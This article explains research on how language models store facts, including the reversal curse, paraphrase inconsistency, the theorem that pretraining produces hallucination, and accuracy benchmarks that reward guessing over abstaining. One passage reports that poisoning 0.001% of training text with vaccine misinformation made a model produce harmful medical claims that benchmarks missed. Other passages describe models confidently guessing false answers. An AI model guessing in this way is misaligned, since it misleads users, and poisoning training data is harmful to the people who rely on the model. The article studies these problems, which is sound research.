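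A second test used real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order the names appeared in the training text, and because GPT-4's post-training may have made it avoid questions about private individuals. Base models from the Llama-1 family, which had no such post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than at naming the celebrity.

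Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" adds information about B to the network's representation of A, but need not add information about A to its representation of B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact for a simplified one-layer transformer. This model in effect has a table of weights, with a column for each name in the prompt and a row for each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the weight in Alice's column and Bob's row. A question about Bob's wife uses Bob's column, where all the wives still have equal weights, so the model can only guess.

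### When the reversal problem goes away

Models might fail in this way because they have not learned what relations mean, for example that if A is the father of B, a son, then B is the son of A. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation separately from the effect of word order by training small models from scratch on invented families. If the text says "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the opposite relation but keeps A before B. Under good conditions, models answered over 95% of such questions correctly. They did far worse on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation but reverses the order. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. There was also hardly any gap for a diffusion model, which fills in missing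 words throughout a text instead of working from left to right.

Developers can artificially create text that states a fact in the second order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and with its words reversed, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks. They argue that more web text alone would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. *RECALL* (2025) objects that reverse training is not true generalisation, because the model has trained on every relation in both directions.

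Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what a successful method has to contain. Their models saw most facts in both orders, but the test facts in only one. One method had the network fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, as BERT, an older kind of language model, does. Another kept next-token prediction but put a copy of the sentence with blanks in front of the complete sentence. The percentages are for reversed test facts:

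| Test | Next-token prediction | Blanked copy, then full sentence | Filling in blanks | Either method, first name never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0 | 99.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | near 0 | 16.7 | 60.2 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | near 0 | 45.0 | 86.4 | 0 |

As the last column shows, reading in both directions did not help unless training also required the model to predict A from B. Inside the successful networks, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no distinctive step from one to the other. The networks seem to have stored each fact as two separate entries, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated link.

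Ma and colleagues report an apparent exception, in which a billion-parameter model learned to reverse facts without any reversed sentences. They added statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on questions about Bob's wife rose from zero to about 50%. However, the added sentence about Alice nearly gives the answer, because the text already identifies Alice's husband as Bob. The simpler "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. Accuracy was near 100% when the names were one-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens, so the method is far from a general solution.

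None of these 2026 experiments measured the failure rate of the largest current models, but they show that transformers can avoid the failure. Whether a model fails depends on which predictions its training text requires, and for common facts, web text requires predictions in both directions.

### The same question in other words

A database would use the same record to answer "Where was Anya Forger born?" and "Which city is Anya Forger's birthplace?" The training loss treats the two questions as separate contexts and has no term that compares the answers. Training still favors sharing what the network has learned between them, because storing a fact once takes less capacity than storing it for every wording. This makes some consistency likely, especially for facts that the training text puts in many ways, but the effect weakens as the wording becomes unusual.

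Yanai Elazar and colleagues published the first large test, ParaRel, in 2021, with 328 phrasings of 38 relations. BERT models completed two phrasings of the same fact with the same word only about 60% of the time. Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones can still complete different phrasings of a fact inconsistently.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but lead other models into error. They counted only questions that a model had first answered correctly. On PopQA, the benchmark with many obscure facts, the results in percent were:

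| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Then wrong on one paraphrase | Then wrong on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.9 | 37.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.6 | 38.1 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.7 | 46.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0 | 49.8 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.5 | 8.3 | 17.6 |

The paraphrases were designed to cause errors, so ordinary users would not see these error rates. Another model judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the paraphrase writer was trained against that judge. The writer may have learned to change the meaning in ways the judge misses, which would inflate all the figures. The differences between models are more reliable. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was far more consistent than the rest. It also answered many more of the original questions correctly, which suggests that when a model stores a fact securely enough to recall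 it with one wording, it can usually recall it with others.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) used a gentler change. They put a harmless sentence before the unchanged question, such as "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about the singer Rosalía. For each question, they collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the answers shifted. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a randomly chosen correct answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time. By the same measure, the models' stated confidence did no better than chance. On questions about statistics, the figure for stability was only 60%, although newer models were generally more stable there.

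Giving the same answer across contexts is useful evidence that a model has stored a fact, but a model can also repeat the same mistake in every context. A database has this weakness too, since a wrong entry gives the same wrong answer to every query.

### People, larger models and retrieval

Human memory does not work like a database either. People find it harder to recite a sequence backwards, forget where they read something, and answer surveys differently when the wording changes. This comparison is a fair reply to the claim that inconsistency proves a model has no knowledge at all, but it is less convincing about reversal. Berglund and colleagues found that training a model on a fact in one order gave it no advantage in the other, and they know of no effect in people as stark. A person who has just learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film would probably at least recognise her name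 when asked about the film.

Scale clearly helps, but at the slow rate Li measured. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helps more with some kinds of question than others. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2023 that models that had learned birth dates did poorly at judging whether someone was born in an even month unless they wrote out the date first. Writing out a stored fact can make it available for the next step, but reasoning helps less when the model cannot recall the fact under a new wording. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, was no more consistent than V3 on PopQA.

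Retrieval is a more direct remedy. A search program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found that this helped most with less popular facts, which the models recalled poorly on their own. A model can also read a retrieved sentence in either direction, and the page usually has a source and date that someone can check. If the harbour master changes, the town can correct its website once. The search program still has to find the right page, and the model has to follow it even when its weights give a higher probability to the previous harbour master.

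## Why accurate training text still leads to false answers

A language model trained only on accurate, up-to-date text would have no false statements to copy, but it could still give false answers. Some questions would have no answer anywhere in the text, and a model that has learned what such answers look like can produce one anyway. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

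The example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). *Nature* published their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. They argue that training on text leads to hallucinations even if the text contains no errors, and that the usual way of scoring finished models then rewards guessing. The argument about training is a theorem. The argument about scoring combines simple arithmetic with a claim about how developers behave, which is much harder to prove.

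### Using a language model as a classifier

The theorem compares two tasks, generating valid text and telling valid text from invalid text. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives E no probability. The model's distribution is q, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to E.

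Any such model is also a classifier. Write |E| for the number of texts in E. The classifier labels a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. To test it, draw half of the test texts from p and the other half at random from E. The share that it labels wrongly is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Nobody has to build this classifier or label any texts, because the model's probabilities already define it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

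err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures one kind of miscalibration.

Imagine a town of 1,000 people, in which every text has the form "Anya Forger was born on 3 May". Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors. People write about all the residents equally often and never make mistakes. The training corpus contains the birthdays of 800 residents, but only the names of the other 200. A good model learns the 800 birthdays, and for everyone else it spreads its probability evenly over the year:

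| Texts | Number | Model's probability for each | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dates, 800 known people | 800 | 1/1,000 | Valid (correct) |
| Right dates, 200 others | 200 | 1/365,000 | Error (wrong) |
| Wrong dates, 800 known people | 291,200 | 0 | Error (correct) |
| Wrong dates, 200 others | 72,800 | 1/365,000 | Error (correct) |

The threshold is 1/364,000, so the 200 missing birthdays fall just below it. They account for a fifth of the probability in genuine text, and genuine text is half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The term |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003, which makes the bound about 0.197 − δ. Since δ is zero for this model, its error rate must be at least about 19.7%. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 72,800/365,000, or 19.9%.

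### Where the terms come from

Each false text above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The factor of 2 arises because this probability is more than twice the text's share of the test.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts. Suppose these texts account for a fifth of the probability in genuine text. If the model is calibrated at the threshold, a fifth of its own output also comes from below it. There are only |V| valid texts, and the model gives each one below the threshold a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, which is very little. The rest of that fifth is false.

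The term |V|/|E| is tiny for questions about birthdays, but it equals 1 for yes-or-no questions, which have one wrong answer for every right one, so the bound becomes useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer.

### Why training keeps δ small

Let T be the set of texts above the threshold. Then

δ = |q(T) − p(T)|

In the town, q(T) and p(T) are both 0.8. A model could avoid every error by dividing all its probability among the 800 birthdays it knows. Then q(T) would be 1, δ would be 0.2, and the bound would drop below zero. But the other 200 birthdays make up a fifth of the text that people in the town write, and this model would have an infinite loss on them. Even if it spread 1% of its probability over those 200 people, its expected loss would be about 0.62 bits per statement higher than the calibrated model's.

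The general argument uses a single adjustment to the model, which multiplies the probability of every text in T by a number s and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss as s changes is q(T) − p(T). If this isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. A network flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment should therefore end up with a δ close to zero.

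Even a model that gave every text the same probability would have this very weak form of calibration. As evidence that base models are calibrated in practice, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but afterwards they matched much less closely. The test used probabilities for the letters A to D, while the assumption is about whole texts near a threshold, so the test supports it only indirectly.

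### Facts that appear once

Nobody can count the birthdays missing from a real corpus, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next item drawn from a source will be new is roughly the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once.

The reason is that if one statement is removed from the sample at random, its fact is missing from the rest only if the statement was a singleton, meaning the only one to give that fact. The removed statement is like one more draw, so the share of singletons approximates how often another draw would give a new fact. In the town, a random sample of 1,609 birthday statements would miss 200 people on average, and about 322 people would appear once. The share of singletons would be 322/1,609, or 20%, which matches the probability that the next statement concerns one of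 the missing people.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, connected this estimate to hallucination in 2024, in a paper called *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The newer version adds questions and the option of abstaining. It concerns arbitrary facts, whose answers are random and independent of each other, so that no pattern helps to predict one from the rest. Write sr for the singleton rate, the share of training examples that give an answer found nowhere else in the training data. With at least 99% probability,

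err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues summarise the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. That is right only for a large corpus. With a million examples, the third term is about 0.12, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is under 8%, whereas with a billion examples that minimum is about 19%.

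The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. Singletons, the birthdays that appear only once, indicate how often such people will come up, but the proof allows that a model can memorise the singletons themselves. Real networks also fail on many facts they have seen, because of limited capacity and forgetting, and these errors are additional to those the bound covers.

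Training cannot depend on answers missing from the data, and the proof relies on this. We can therefore imagine choosing the missing birthdays at random after training. However the classifier labels the possible dates, it will then be wrong half the time on average. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also describes a simple algorithm that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains as often as genuine text does and otherwise picks a date at random.

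### Why spelling escapes the bound

The same theorem covers spelling errors, such as "Greatings. How kan eye help?" But English spelling has patterns that appear millions of times in the training text and apply to new sentences too. A model that has learned them gives misspelled sentences very low probability, so the classifier rarely confuses them with valid ones. With err_iiv near zero, the bound does not force the model to make errors. The same is true of grammar. No such pattern links countries to their capitals, but there are few capitals and each appears many times, so their singleton rate is practically zero.

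A low singleton rate does not guarantee correct answers, because the theorem only gives a minimum error rate. Researchers mention their publications in many places, yet language models are well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network represents such facts badly, which would make the classifier fail for a reason other than rarity. A clearer example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next. Its error rate on this pair is at least one half, however much text it trains on.

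Letter counting seems to be a similar case. DEEPSEEK has one D, but when DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times to count them, it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model reads the word as a few tokens, not as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which can write the letters out one at a time, reliably gets the right answer.

### Models that make no errors

The theorem allows for language models that never hallucinate. A model makes no errors if it always outputs "I don't know" or only recites error-free training documents. The same is true of a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise abstains. A model that matches the distribution of error-free text exactly would also make no errors, but for ordinary text this would take an impossible amount of training data. The other three are poor models of text, and they have a large δ where the bound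 would otherwise require errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, except for base models. As Vempala said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), post-training could in principle reduce them to zero.

Adding statements that an answer is unknown to the training text would not solve the problem. When a biographer writes that someone's date of birth is unknown, this reflects what the biographer knew, which has little to do with what the model has seen. If the training text gives "unknown" for one date of birth in ten, a calibrated model will output "unknown" about one time in ten for people it has no information about, and a made-up date the other nine times.

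The bound also assumes that the model's output is sampled at random from its probabilities. In this example, the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.1 and each date about 0.0025 for a missing person. Always choosing the most probable response would give "unknown" for every missing person and the right date for every known one. This is consistent with the theorem, because a system that always picks the top response has different output probabilities and a large δ. A calibrated model can therefore contain the information needed to abstain, even though sampling from it produces false dates.

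### Testing the link with invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 version of the bound. They call a singleton a monofact, and the bound says that the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, apart from some small terms. (The two reviewers named on the published paper were Kalai and Vempala.)

The first experiments used bigram models trained on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. To vary the monofact rate, the number of copies of each record was drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which a few records are very common and most are rare. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true records. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration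 also rose, so the hallucination rate could stay well below the monofact rate without violating the bound.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Fewer monofacts again meant fewer hallucinations, which agrees with the theory. But when the sample size is fixed, a lower monofact rate also means the model sees fewer different facts, each more often, so the experiments can't separate the effect of monofacts from that of repetition.

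In a more surprising test, Miao and Kearns made the models miscalibrated on purpose. They took a dataset with a monofact rate of about 28% and, towards the end of training, repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. This made the smallest T5 model overconfident about those biographies, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly, but hallucinations would have stayed high.

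The 40% figure is unlikely to carry over to today's chat models. Most current language models, like GPT-2, process text from left to right throughout, whereas T5 has a separate component that processes the input. In the GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, and repeating them early reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10%. Repeating them at both stages helped none of the models. Still, the experiment shows that hallucinations can fall while miscalibration rises and the monofact rate stays the same, as the theory allows. Repetition also has a drawback, because a model that puts more probability on a few repeated biographies will bring them up more often when it writes freely.

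### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers can change a calibrated base model through post-training, which has greatly reduced hallucinations. To explain why some remain, Kalai and colleagues look at how benchmarks score answers. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability c of being right, a guess earns c points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

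Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)L, which is above zero only if

c > L/(1 + L)

The thresholds for penalties of 1, 3 and 9 are 50%, 75% and 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) These are the expected scores for answering, where abstaining always scores 0:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
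|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The nine include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users out of 10. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a hallucination.

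Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. On the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, they gave these results, in percent:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini in its normal mode, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, it scores −56 to GPT-5-mini's −5. The last row shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to abstain. When it was told to guess, its share of correct answers rose by about 6 points and its share of wrong answers by 56. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, compared with more than four in ten on the questions it had chosen to answer.

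### Stating the penalty in the question

Researchers have long known that penalties for wrong answers discourage guessing, and some school examinations use them. The new element in Kalai and colleagues' proposal is an "open rubric", in which each question comes with a sentence giving the penalty for a wrong answer or the credit for abstaining. A mistake about a lift's load limit matters more than one about an acronym, so a model has to guess how cautious to be if the penalty is unstated. With the penalty stated, the same model can guess under one set of rules and abstain under another. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such rules to the main benchmarks, because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

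In February 2026 they tried this on four models that were then among the strongest. They used a simple method to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and then with this method:

| Model | Accuracy, rules not stated | Penalty 1, rules not stated | Accuracy, rules stated | Penalty 1, rules stated |
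|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The first two columns imply that the method cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions. But the model's accuracy fell by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the rules were stated, the method improved every model's score.

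Part of that result follows from the design. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the method with one that picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The comparison fairly tests what a developer could do with two attempts, but it does not show that one fixed method scores best under every rule. Stating the rules also did not make the models abstain often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the checking step, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

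### Objections and other explanations

Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, objects in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model which answers "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. Penalties for wrong answers partly address this, because such a model always scores 0, below any model that answers when it has good reason to be confident. But open rubrics leave the choice of penalty to whoever writes the test, and, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people who use a chatbot rarely say how sure they want it to be. A model could therefore do well on open rubrics and still misjudge how much caution an ordinary question needs.

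Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* instead attributes guessing to next-token training itself. It argues that models always guess because training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. This isn't quite right about the loss, because any probability placed on a wrong token is taken from the right one. But a base model can't leave a blank, and the explanation is close to the theorem's result about pretraining. It explains finished assistants less well, since GPT-5-mini also went through next-token training and declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions.

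Nobody has shown that benchmark scoring caused the remaining hallucinations, for instance by training two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing them. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, points to a more direct route through reinforcement learning. If training rewards correct answers and gives nothing for abstaining, the incentive to guess shapes the model's weights, and not just a developer's choice between models. This mechanism seems more convincing, although how much it contributes will depend on each company's rewards, which are mostly secret.

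Research on the internal workings of one assistant suggests that some hallucinations in assistants have a different cause, a faulty check of whether the model has stored the answer. Anthropic found that the model had a circuit for declining to answer, which was active by default (described in Naru News, *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?*, 2026). A signal for familiar names switched the circuit off. If a name was familiar but the model had not stored the answer, the signal could still do so, and the model then made up an answer. A model that had learned to guess on every test would not decline by default. The finding is compatible with the theorem, which covers base models.

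Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is a permanent limit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats some rate of hallucination as guaranteed by fundamental limits and imperfect data, and made worse by scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a database with a calculator, which never hallucinates. Both positions can be right, because that system answers very few questions. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, that finds a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or be unable to produce some valid text.

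The effect of more training text on the errors depends on what the text contains. More pages about the same people lower the singleton rate, while pages about new people can keep it high. If new facts keep appearing but become rarer as the text grows, as in Pan and colleagues' model, the errors shrink only slowly. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, reads the theorem less accurately, as proof that a larger training corpus cannot eliminate the errors.

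A model that can look up missing facts with a search engine can still give false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. Results from HalluHard, a benchmark built on 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, suggest that models also misreport sources they do find. As The Decoder reported in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. On the research questions, the share of references with errors, such as sources that don't exist, fell from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases the source still did not support what the model claimed. Missing facts cannot explain these errors, because the model had found a real source. Newer models may do better.

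## How models learn falsehoods from text, and what they represent about truth

Even accurate training text leaves gaps that a model may fill with made-up answers, and ordinary text also contains false answers for it to copy. For example, many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, although studies have found no such effect. Suppose that 70% of the texts that discuss this in some context say it does, and 30% say it doesn't. A model that matches the text gives the false answer a probability of 0.7, and its expected loss is

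0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) = 0.88 bits

A model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of

0.7 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.99) = 4.66 bits

Further training would therefore make the more truthful model less truthful, until it too gave the false answer a probability of 0.7. Greedy decoding raises the share of false answers to 100%, because it always picks the more probable answer.

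A falsehood can be very rare in the whole corpus and still do damage, because its effect depends on the share of false texts in a given context. Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with vaccine misinformation made the model more likely to produce harmful medical statements, though its scores on standard medical benchmarks stayed about the same.

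### TruthfulQA and model size

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that have high likelihood under the training distribution. GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 is not one, because nothing in the training text makes that answer likely. As models grow and predict text better, they should get more multiplications right but also repeat popular misconceptions more often.

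To test this, the researchers wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects from health and law to superstition. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. The researchers recorded separately whether an answer was informative. The best model was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. The table compares it with one person who had internet access, in percent:

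| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58 | 21 | 42 |
| Person | 94 | 87 | 6 |

Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, open models similar to GPT-3, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

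As the mirror example suggests, small models did well partly because their answers were uninformative. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot be vague. The choice of questions could also have distorted the comparison. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of them by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and dropping any that it consistently answered correctly. This lowers that model's score relative to the others, but it less obviously explains the trend in GPT-Neo/J. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the form of the questions probably did not cause the larger models' lower scores.

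The trend did not last. In December 2021 OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering and avoided falsehoods on about 75% of the questions. Several newer model families improved slowly with size on the multiple-choice version. OpenAI's InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, chose the true option 28.5% of the time, compared with 26% for a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. In 2023 Meta reported that the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 33% for its smallest Llama 2 base model to 50% for its largest. Post-training cannot explain that improvement, because these were base models. For GPT-4, however, OpenAI reported that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and that post-training improved it greatly.

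A larger model learns popular misconceptions better, but it also learns better which kinds of text contain them, and the original prediction probably left out this second effect. A question that follows several correct answers may look more like part of a reference page than a chat about bad luck.

High scores on TruthfulQA are now weak evidence that a model is truthful. Its questions have been on the web since 2021 and may be in the training data of newer models. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that one could pick the right answer about 80% of the time without reading the question, by applying a few simple rules to the answer options. Evans and others have since released a multiple-choice version that avoids this flaw.

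### When true and false solutions compete

Nobody knows how often each misconception appears in web text, so TruthfulQA cannot show whether a model states the truth more often than its training text does. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled how often errors appeared by training small transformers on computer-generated mathematics problems. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its revised version withdraws several claims from the first.

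Each of 5,000 problems appears twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The correct solution might simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, and the wrong one to 2x + 11. The errors are random in one corpus and coherent in another, meaning that a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, produces every error for a given type of problem.

A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution half the probability. To find out whether a model does better than that, researchers usually compare the correct solution with one wrong solution. This pairwise test is biased when errors can take many forms. Suppose there are 12 possible errors and the model cannot predict which one a text will contain. If it has learned only the frequencies, it gives 0.5 to the correct solution and about 0.04 to each wrong one. The correct solution then wins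 every pairwise comparison, with 92% of the pair's combined probability, although the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that matches the frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors can take. The results, in percent, were:

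| Parameters | Random errors: share against all wrong solutions | Random errors: share against one wrong solution | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

With random errors, only the largest network gave the correct solutions a share above chance, by 9 points, whereas the two pairwise measures suggest 28 and 37 points. Small networks also give probability to strings that never appear in training, so their low shares don't show a preference for errors. When trained on a related corpus without errors, the smallest network gave the correct solution a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second corpus with random errors, the largest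 network's share was 59.4%, and the preference for correct solutions was already present at 12 million parameters.

With coherent errors, each problem has only one possible wrong solution, so there is nothing to add up. Networks of every size did not favour the truth. Their shares were slightly below 50% because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. For solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

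When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions in the training data, the networks preferred the errors. The smallest network preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. The same pattern held for Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had consistently replaced names, for example by changing every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Networks trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

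The loss function explains the results for coherent errors, but it makes the 59% for random errors surprising. An ideal predictor of that corpus would give the correct solution exactly half the probability, so favouring correct solutions raises the network's loss. This bias must come from how real networks learn, plausibly because correct solutions follow rules that a network can learn once, whereas it has to memorise random errors one at a time.

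The first version of the paper took this idea further, arguing that because low loss means short code, networks favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes more bits to describe. Its main evidence came from corpora in which each error followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. The correct solution won 79% of pairs with two false rules, up from 47% with one. But its share against all the wrong solutions combined was 47.8%, almost the same as the 47.9% with one rule. The apparent gain arose because the network split the false probability between two strings. In another test, a single false rule stored between 1 and 64 constants, and the correct solution's share did not rise as constants were added.

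Krestnikov withdraws this claim in the revised version, along with the claims that coherent errors bring the share below chance and that the preference for the truth exists at every model size. The title still refers to compression, but Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments and not as something they measured.

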